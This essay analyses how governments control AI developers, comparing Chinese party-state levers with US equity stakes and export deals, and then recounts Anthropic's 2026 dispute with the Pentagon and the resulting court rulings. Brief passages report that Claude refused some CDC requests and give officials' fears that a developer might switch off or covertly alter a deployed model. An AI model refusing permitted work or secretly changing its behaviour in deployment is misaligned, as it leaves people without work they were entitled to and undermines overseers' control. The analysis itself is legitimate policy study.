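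Ownership makes it more expensive for a government to punish a company, although a government with half the votes may not need to. With a 1 percent share and a veto, a government would bear almost none of the financial damage from punishing the company, and could block decisions without threatening it.

Party-state capitalism controls firms partly by putting pressure on the people who run them. An AI developer might survive losing a contract, but its founder may be unwilling to risk prison or a ban on leaving the country. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai recount that the property developer Ren Zhiqiang was sentenced to eighteen years in prison, officially for corruption, after criticising Xi Jinping. In 2020 the authorities also halted the share sale of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, after he criticised regulators.

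The same control can close foreign markets. Pearson and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. Beijing tightens its hold on companies to protect the party, and foreign governments then treat those companies as extensions of the Chinese state and restrict them. The restrictions reduce the companies' outside options and leave them more dependent on Beijing. State platform capitalism can produce a similar dependence, since a developer that wins foreign customers with its government's support may lose them if that support ends.

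### How Beijing controls its AI developers

Licensing is among the best-documented controls because the rules are public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. A developer that refuses can lose access to its home market. But these rules mostly affect the output that Chinese users see, so they are weaker evidence that Beijing can direct a developer's conduct abroad.

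Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids domestic organisations from giving critical data to foreign countries. Pearson and colleagues treat both laws as binding private companies to the state's security work. The text of Article 7 is public, but its secrecy requirement makes it hard to know how often officials have invoked it against an AI developer.

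State funding is well documented for some companies. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. DeepSeek, by contrast, was backed by a hedge fund. City governments often compete to host promising companies, so Zhipu's funding may show that it bargained well rather than that it took orders. The US government had also put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which made its position abroad difficult.

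State investors have bought small stakes, generally under 3 percent, in many Chinese companies. During the stock market crash of 2015, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion renminbi of shares and ended up holding shares in half of all listed companies. Pearson and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to manage risk rather than to put capital to its most productive use. A state shareholding in a Chinese technology company is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that officials wanted to direct that company.

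Special management shares are more revealing because they carry extra votes or other governance rights. The first case was in 2016, when the party newspaper *People's Daily* bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content. State investors took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat in 2021, and 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba now build frontier models, but these shares were aimed at media businesses, and the best-known cases do not involve younger developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

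Party cells are widespread, but their influence is harder to establish. By 2018 about 1.88 million companies outside the state sector had them, or 73 percent of the total. Party rules had long called for a cell in any organisation with more than three party members, though officials enforced them lightly before Xi. Some owners fear that the cells will interfere in management. A large AI developer very likely has a cell, but that doesn't show whether the cell only organises study sessions or also decides who may use a model.

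Procurement gives the state another way to reward cooperation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites plans for government purchases and leasing of computing power in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, as well as pressure on central state enterprises to invest in computing and support open-source projects. The article calls the result a "strategic exoskeleton" around private developers. The plans are well documented, but they do not show how much revenue a given developer would lose if officials stopped buying from it.

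Beijing also guides companies' choice of chips. In August 2025, the press reported that officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. Nvidia had weakened the chip to satisfy American export rules. In September, the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. This is stronger evidence of control than a general policy of self-reliance, because the companies had been trying to buy the chip. However, most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the instructions have changed with relations between Beijing and Washington.

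### Travel limits on AI staff

China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Officials became more concerned about losing talent and technology after Meta bought the AI company Manus, a deal Beijing later made Meta undo.

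In September the restrictions grew to include some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need official approval even for short trips abroad. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the families of all restricted staff need approval. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) adds that officials expect the restrictions to cover more people, and that similar ones already applied to nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies.

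New exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. 吳 treats the rules as the legal basis for the wider restrictions. 黃 describes narrower wording, which covers citizens who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that could endanger that security. On 黃's reading, the rules do not obviously explain why an engineer who has broken no law would need permission for a family holiday.

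The regulation is public, but the accounts of how officials treat AI staff and their families all trace back to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. If those accounts are right, the restrictions are a powerful form of control without ownership. A developer can hardly move abroad if its best researchers cannot leave, and each researcher loses the outside option of a job in California. The restrictions may eventually backfire if ambitious young researchers emigrate before they become important enough to restrict.

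### Where Chinese developers have had their way

Chinese companies have sometimes persuaded regulators to change rules. The first draft of the generative AI rules, published in April 2023, would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and academics commented, regulators kept their licensing system but set terms that developers could meet. The final version required effective measures to improve data quality, and exempted research that had not reached the public.

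Developers have also resisted, or at least not followed, official preferences about chips. According to press reports in August 2025, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but the company returned to Nvidia chips for training after repeated technical problems. DeepSeek was probably claiming that it could not comply, more than refusing to. Such a claim can be an effective bargaining tactic, because officials who want a leading model cannot easily insist on hardware that won't produce one.

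InternetUA also relays a report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If so, two leading developers had been sending Chinese users' data to an American model while Beijing was trying to stop technology and information from leaking abroad. The investigation suggests that officials did not know everything the companies were doing.

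In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Angela Zhang and Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company such as Apple, which builds a platform, sets the standards and lets others compete on it, rather than describing a system of orders and obedience. Private companies lead in most of the industries where China is ahead, and competition is so fierce that the government sometimes has to restrain it. This account explains China's large number of developers better than central planning does. It explains travel bans less well, because they go well beyond setting standards.

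According to the Cairo Review, the state's problem is how to exercise authority without driving away the people who make private developers useful. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, unlike Anthropic, which had engineers working inside the US National Security Agency. This is disputed, as American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping China's military. The known examples of pushback by Chinese developers concern technical choices and the details of rules, and none involves openly refusing a security demand, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

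### Washington's stake in Intel

The US government has started buying shares as well. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, using money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. According to Chen, the government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his past business ties to China.

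The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Chen concludes that the administration has shown little interest in using its shares to change how companies behave, though it could still pressure one by threatening to sell. The Intel deal does influence whether the company keeps control of its manufacturing business, because the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of that business within five years. This makes giving up control more expensive for the other shareholders whenever the market price is above $20. Intel also promised to keep supplying chips to the military.

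The Pentagon went further with MP Materials, which mines rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for 15 percent of the company and became its largest shareholder. It also lent MP $150 million, guaranteed minimum prices for some products and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market rate. In return, MP may not buy back its own shares. As a lender and customer, the Pentagon therefore has more influence over MP than its 15 percent stake alone would give it.

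These purchases concern the AI supply chain, not AI developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that parts of this chain are far more concentrated than the use of frontier models, which may explain why a government would start there. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index sums the squares of companies' or countries' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly the score of a market split equally among nine companies. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. A government that controls one of these scarce inputs can affect every developer that needs it.

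The comparison probably understates Washington's interest in individual developers, because ordinary use of AI can be spread across many companies, but only a few build the most capable models. Owning part of Intel gives the government little control over developers for now, since most of them depend on chips that Nvidia designs and Taiwan's TSMC makes. That would change if Intel became the main alternative to TSMC.

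By June 2026 Trump had also expressed interest in government stakes in leading AI developers. The Cairo Review describes the Intel purchase as a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because Intel was struggling and had already been promised public money, while the leading developers can raise far larger sums from private investors. A developer would presumably sell shares to the government to gain something other than capital, such as an export licence or protection from a hostile order.

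### Nvidia's payments for access to China

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15.

Presidents rarely describe a bargain with a company so openly. Nvidia's outside option was to sell none of these chips in China, so keeping 85 percent of the revenue was an improvement as long as it covered the extra costs. Washington gained money but weakened its security argument for the ban, because a 15 percent payment would not make the chips safer if they were too dangerous to sell.

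The arrangement also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation implementing the agreement. Meanwhile, Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October. Fifteen percent of that would be about $7.5 million, a trivial sum for both Nvidia and the US government.

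In December 2025 Trump announced a new arrangement under which Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and the government would take 25 percent. In January 2026 the administration replaced this legally doubtful charge on exports with a tariff on imports. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, would enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and Nvidia would pay the 25 percent on entry.

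According to press reports, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about buying the H200 soon after Trump's announcement. But in February 2026 Nvidia said it had yet to earn any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. Each sale therefore needed approval from both governments, and either could block it. Washington tightened its chip limits again shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, so a company that has paid for access once cannot count on keeping it.

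### Public support for data centres

Washington also supports AI developers without buying their shares. Chen calls this "derisking", meaning the state makes private investment safer or more profitable. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to arrange loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for data centres. That month the Department of Energy offered sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky. By January 2026 the White House had given few details of the financial support.

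Tax policy had a more immediate effect. The government exempted computer equipment from its new tariffs, an exemption that cost it an estimated $19 billion in 2025, and let companies deduct the full cost of certain investments at once. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Its Stargate project uses no public funds but could benefit from such tax changes.

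Another order of July 2025 created a programme to export American AI as a package of chips, data systems, models and applications. The government can support selected projects with loans, political risk insurance and, through its development finance agency, equity. This resembles state platform capitalism quite closely, because public finance helps American companies win foreign customers while tying foreign governments to American technology. A developer that joins strengthens its foreign business, but part of that business then depends on Washington's continued support.

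### State capitalism, improvised deals or corporate capture

Together, these measures look like a move towards state capitalism. The government owns shares in strategic companies, takes a cut of sales to a rival and helps to finance private construction. Musacchio and Lazzarini's definition would cover most of these practices if they became widespread. Chen sees an industrial policy in them, but called the sums modest in January 2026.

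These deals can be called improvised because each has its own terms and legal basis. Intel's came from a subsidy law, MP's from emergency powers over defence production and Nvidia's from export licences. The terms penalise Intel for selling its factories and limit what MP can do with its cash, but the government asked Nvidia mainly for money. A settled policy would presumably specify which companies the government should invest in and what it wants them to do.

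Others think the companies are in charge. In *AI First*, Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) describe "a corporate takeover of state capacity", in which investors shape policy from inside the government and the public pays for the infrastructure. They calculate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. They also point to government purchasing, weak antitrust enforcement and power plants that stay open to supply data centres.

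Capture explains the tax breaks and permits well, since large technology companies wanted them and got them. It explains less well the pressure on Intel's chief executive and the treatment of Anthropic in 2026. A company that had captured the state would not expect to be removed from federal agencies. Yau and colleagues also report that local opposition helped to block or delay 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, so the industry's influence in Washington was not enough to get every project built on schedule.

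The record so far fits improvised deals best, with capture as a partial explanation for the subsidies. Companies got what they wanted when the president wanted it too, and had to pay when they needed his permission. The state-capitalist reading would be stronger if the government started voting its shares against company boards, or if a later president kept the stakes and used them for a consistent purpose.

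China's system differs from the American one mainly in how many controls the state can combine. Beijing can license a developer's model, influence its choice of chips, appoint a director and stop its engineers from travelling. Washington has used some of these powers, but American companies can sue, criticise the president and hire whom they like. This difference matters when a developer is deciding whether to refuse a demand, even when a single American order is as severe as a Chinese one.

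### Nationalisation as a bargaining outcome

The Cairo Review treats nationalisation as the far end of a range of controls. A government can start by requiring developers to report large training runs and safety tests, then require its approval for some releases. Later it might direct computing power to its own projects or keep certain models in secure facilities. Private shareholders could still own the developer throughout. The article concludes that Washington is moving in this direction under pressure, while Beijing has less reason to seize anything because it already has so many means of control.

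The argument for full state control is strongest if a model could help users launch devastating cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A private company would then be making public safety decisions that most countries leave to governments. A state owner could also guarantee the armed forces access to the model, protect the weights more closely and keep the profits for the public. The Cairo Review suggests that a recognised jump in dangerous capabilities, military dependence on a model or a Chinese breakthrough could push Washington towards a takeover.

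However, a developer's value depends heavily on people who could resign if the government took it over. A takeover would also raise disputes over compensation, intellectual property and constitutional rights that courts could not resolve quickly. It would give one government direct control of a very powerful technology and leave fewer outsiders able to refuse an abusive request. A rival state could see the takeover as preparation for conflict and respond by tightening control over its own developers.

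Bargaining theory also gives a reason to expect governments to threaten nationalisation more often than they carry it out. Suppose cooperation between a developer and its government is worth 100 units, but a seized developer would be worth only 60 because researchers would leave and foreign customers would stop buying. The threat's effect depends on how much the government would have to pay the owners.

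| Compensation to the owners | Government gets from seizure | Government gets from a deal | Developer gets from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

With compensation of 30, each side would get 30 from a seizure. A deal saves the 40 units that a takeover would waste, and Nash's rule splits them evenly, so each side gets 50. With compensation of 10, the government would get 50 from a seizure and 70 from a deal. Both sides should prefer a deal in either case, but lower compensation gives the government a larger share of it. Porcaro's question about seizing Anthropic at a discount therefore matters even if nobody intends to seize it.

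A government might still choose a takeover if it did not trust the developer to keep its side of the deal. For example, if officials expected the next model to make the company much harder to control, they would have little reason to rely on its promise to cooperate later. A crisis could also leave no time to negotiate. Both situations are more plausible with AI than with copper because a developer's capabilities can change a great deal in a year.

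Close state direction avoids some of the drawbacks of a takeover. The developer can keep its employees' shares, its private investors and some of its foreign customers, while the government decides the few questions it cares about most. But the company remains responsible for decisions it did not make. The Cairo Review predicts that foreign buyers will find Chinese open-weight models more attractive if Washington can restrict American ones without much explanation. This would also hurt the government, because a developer with fewer foreign customers has less money to spend on its next model.

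### Ownership as evidence of control

A government can own most of a company and still leave it much freedom. Norway holds 67 percent of the energy company Equinor, but its policy is to act through shareholders' meetings and leave commercial decisions to the board. The US government's shares in Intel give it even less say over which customers the company serves. In June 2026 the US government owned no part of Anthropic, yet its export order led the company to cut off foreign customers it wanted to keep.

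Ownership is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a firm an instrument of its government. The better test is what the firm would lose by refusing a government demand. Its shareholder register can help to estimate that loss, as can a list of its licences, its chip suppliers and its engineers who need permission to travel.

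## Developers as partners of their home government

A developer is its home government's partner only while each has something the other wants and either can refuse a deal without intolerable consequences. The terms must also serve some of each side's goals.

American developers mostly agreed with Washington in 2025, so that year is a good guide to what they trade with the government. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon better shows the consequences of refusing.

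### What developers and Washington exchange

Chatham House, the London think tank, describes a rise in "patriotic tech". OpenAI and Anthropic, like Alphabet and Microsoft, sought contracts with the US and allied defence ministries and presented themselves as supporting American goals. Chatham House expects the companies and the armed forces to become more dependent on each other. It also suggests that governments may come under pressure to support the AI market if investors lose confidence, which would be worth more to developers than any single contract.

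Developers most urgently want electricity and permits. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants that supply them. The order helps only partly, because utilities, state regulators and local councils control many of the approvals. In return, the president wanted the companies to help him avoid blame for rising electricity bills. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several other companies, which wanted to build faster, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power their data centres need.

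Many developers would also prefer one national rulebook to fifty state laws. Congress has been reluctant to give them one, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, so developers gained federal support in court but not yet the national rulebook they wanted. Developers were also divided, as Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and supported a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans.

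The government gets capable models in return. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the company's suit against the Pentagon. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1, presumably to build familiarity and goodwill more than to earn revenue.

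### Selling American AI abroad

Washington also wants other countries to adopt American chips and models. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, companies form consortia and propose packages for particular countries, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support. Members must still comply with export controls, which are one of the government's strongest powers over developers.

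The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025 and spent the following weeks collecting comments on basic questions, such as who could join a consortium. The programme contributed little to Stargate UAE, the best-known American AI project abroad. Washington and Abu Dhabi had presented plans for the campus two months before Trump signed the order, so direct negotiation between the two governments helped the developer more than the programme did.

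OpenAI launched its own version of the same idea, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and support start-ups. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI said it would coordinate with the US government, and aimed for ten projects at first. It described the offer as a way to spread "democratic AI", although the first partner, the UAE, is not a democracy.

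By early December 2026, the Abu Dhabi site was not yet in normal use and the British project was on hold. These were modest results after nineteen months, but Washington had already secured an Emirati promise of matching investment in the United States, and OpenAI had gained a base in a region with a lot of money to invest.

The British pause is also some evidence that OpenAI could refuse. The company had announced Stargate UK during Trump's state visit in September 2025, when both governments were celebrating their cooperation on technology. Even so, Washington does not appear to have punished OpenAI for pausing the project. The US government probably cared much less about a data centre in Britain than about military use of AI, so this was a fairly easy test.

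### US pressure on foreign digital rules

American companies also get diplomatic backing against foreign taxes and regulations. A company's threat to leave Canada over a 3 percent tax would not be very convincing, because the company would lose more revenue than it saved. But the US government can threaten Canadian exports unrelated to the tax. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In Ramamurti's two-tier model, this is a home state changing the general rules before any company negotiates with the host.

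Europe conceded less. In August 2025 the European Union confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, but it kept its main laws on platforms and AI. Trump then threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that had digital taxes and regulations. The European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September and Elon Musk's X €120 million in December. Later that month the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in response, including Mistral.

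In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI law, but European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure mattered. Britain kept its digital services tax, and in December 2025 Washington suspended a technology agreement the two countries had signed three months earlier. Canada's retreat is therefore the clearest success of American pressure.

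The US government was bargaining for some firms much more than others. Canada's tax applied to online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so Google, Meta and Amazon had much more to gain from its removal than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The threat to restrict chip exports could have hurt Nvidia and any developer with a data centre abroad. Companies also disagreed about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it despite American officials' objections, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

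Diplomatic backing can also reduce a developer's foreign sales. Chatham House reports that many governments are looking for alternatives to foreign AI suppliers, and expects friction as Washington and Beijing protect the market positions of their "champions". A finance ministry that has just dropped a tax under threat may not want to run its services on a model from the country that threatened it. That reluctance would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic even if they had never asked for help with the tax.

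### The limits on Claude

Anthropic was a willing military supplier before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

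In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the Pentagon's demand a general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

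Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought AI made possible surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so it could be lawful and still dangerous. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. Better models might overcome the weapons objection, but they would make the surveillance concern worse.

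The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions mattered even though they were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means, so the military could have signed the terms and ignored them. But the department would then have been violating its own contract, and a soldier or contractor who knew of the breach might have reported it.

### The ultimatum and the orders of February 2026

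Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other federal agency, or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

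These threats rest on opposite assumptions, because a government has little need to compel a supplier it can easily replace. The Pentagon may have been unsure whether it could easily replace Anthropic, or it may simply have listed everything that could hurt the company.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under those terms, Anthropic could also lose customers outside the government. An aircraft-parts maker that supplied the military and used Claude to answer its emails would have had to stop using Claude or give up its military business.

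Agencies reacted quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the housing finance regulator announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products.

The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon was still willing to buy from a company it had just declared a security risk. It had also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

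### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each law went through the courts separately. This is why reports about whether the designation survived often seem to contradict each other.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
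| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Interim decision | 26 March: blocked | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck down | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction also blocked Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Semafor called it a symbolic victory that reduced the risk of the company becoming an "industry pariah" and losing customers outside defence.

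In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the two decisions together left Anthropic able to work with other agencies but not to sell to the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could still use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

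Judge Lin struck down one designation in August, but Michael announced in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the law, since her ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation three weeks later.

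### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who commands the armed forces. Elected leaders and their appointees decide which military operations are lawful and necessary, and voters can hold them responsible, but nobody elected Anthropic. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei had written that military decisions belong to the government, but from the Pentagon's point of view, he was still deciding which of those decisions Claude could support.

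The government also pointed to several incidents. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports connected to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic did not stop a military operation in any of these incidents, but a commander who heard of them might reasonably worry that it could do so in the future.

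The Pentagon also depends on Anthropic for updates. Anthropic cannot change a model already running on military systems, but it trains every replacement. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the majority's view, Anthropic could be a risk under the 2018 law without bad intentions, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

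The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It accepted that Hegseth could exclude the company entirely instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a narrower version of the argument. Thayer accepts that courts may review security decisions and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they will have in a crisis. This argument supports removing Claude from military systems, but gives much less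 support to a ban at the housing finance regulator.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. In the company's view, the government instead used a security law to punish it for disagreeing publicly.

Judge Lin largely agreed. She found no sign that the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before March 2026, although the same restrictions had been in place for two years. The government's justification was a four-page memo dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. It cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust the company. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had acted without first giving the company a hearing.

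The government's technical argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't access, change or switch off a deployed model. By 24 March Michael was arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

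She also ruled that the law applied only to an adversary who would sabotage or subvert a system, not to a supplier that openly stated its terms. The law did not allow Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

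Appeals court judge Karen LeCraft Henderson also sided with Anthropic. At the May hearing, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government." In her dissent, she argued that the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Under her reading, the Pentagon could still use ordinary contracting to stop buying Claude.

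The courts disagreed most sharply about motive, and there is evidence on both sides. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the appeals court. But the dispute was already in the news by then, and both Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology when they announced the penalties. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but it explains less convincingly why every agency and military contractor had to cut ties too.

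The size of the penalty affects the bargaining relationship more than the government's motive does. A developer that expects to lose billions if it refuses has a strong reason to comply, whether the government wants to punish its speech or only to secure a contract term. Judge Lin's distinction between choosing another supplier and imposing a wider sanction is therefore close to the distinction between treating a developer as a partner and treating it as an instrument.

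### What the refusal cost

Losing the Pentagon agreement itself, worth up to $100 million a year, was a minor setback for Anthropic. But the company told the court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cut income from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent.

Anthropic suffered some damage before the March injunction. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about associating with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions. Anthropic is suing over its losses, so it has a reason to estimate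 them generously, and the court record documents the losses it feared more clearly than those it suffered.

The government replied that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that it had kept its federal contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had blocked most of the measures for five months. She was probably right about the contracts, but demand for Claude must also have contributed a lot to the rise in valuation.

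Anthropic could bear the consequences of refusing, at least with the injunction in place. A loss of $2 billion would be about 3 percent of annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. It would have been a much larger share in March, when the company was smaller. A start-up that sold mainly to the armed forces and their contractors might not have survived until the judge's final decision. The ability to refuse may therefore depend on having a large civilian business.

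Agreeing would have had drawbacks too. Anthropic said that dropping the restrictions would undermine its founding purpose, and it might also have lost employees who had joined because of that purpose. Such losses are hard to measure, but they help explain why a company would risk billions over uses of Claude that the Pentagon might never have ordered.

### How rival suppliers changed the government's position

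OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon and OpenAI said it included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. The agreement gave the Pentagon another frontier supplier, which improved its outside option in Nash's sense.

The move took longer than the announcements implied. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices until the start of September, 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would follow within weeks and that the department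 was deploying frontier models adapted for military use. The Pentagon could replace Claude, but it needed more than half a year, and it was fighting a war for part of that time.

Neither these figures nor the department's announcement in June shows how well the new models work. A loss of quality could have remained secret, especially in classified work.

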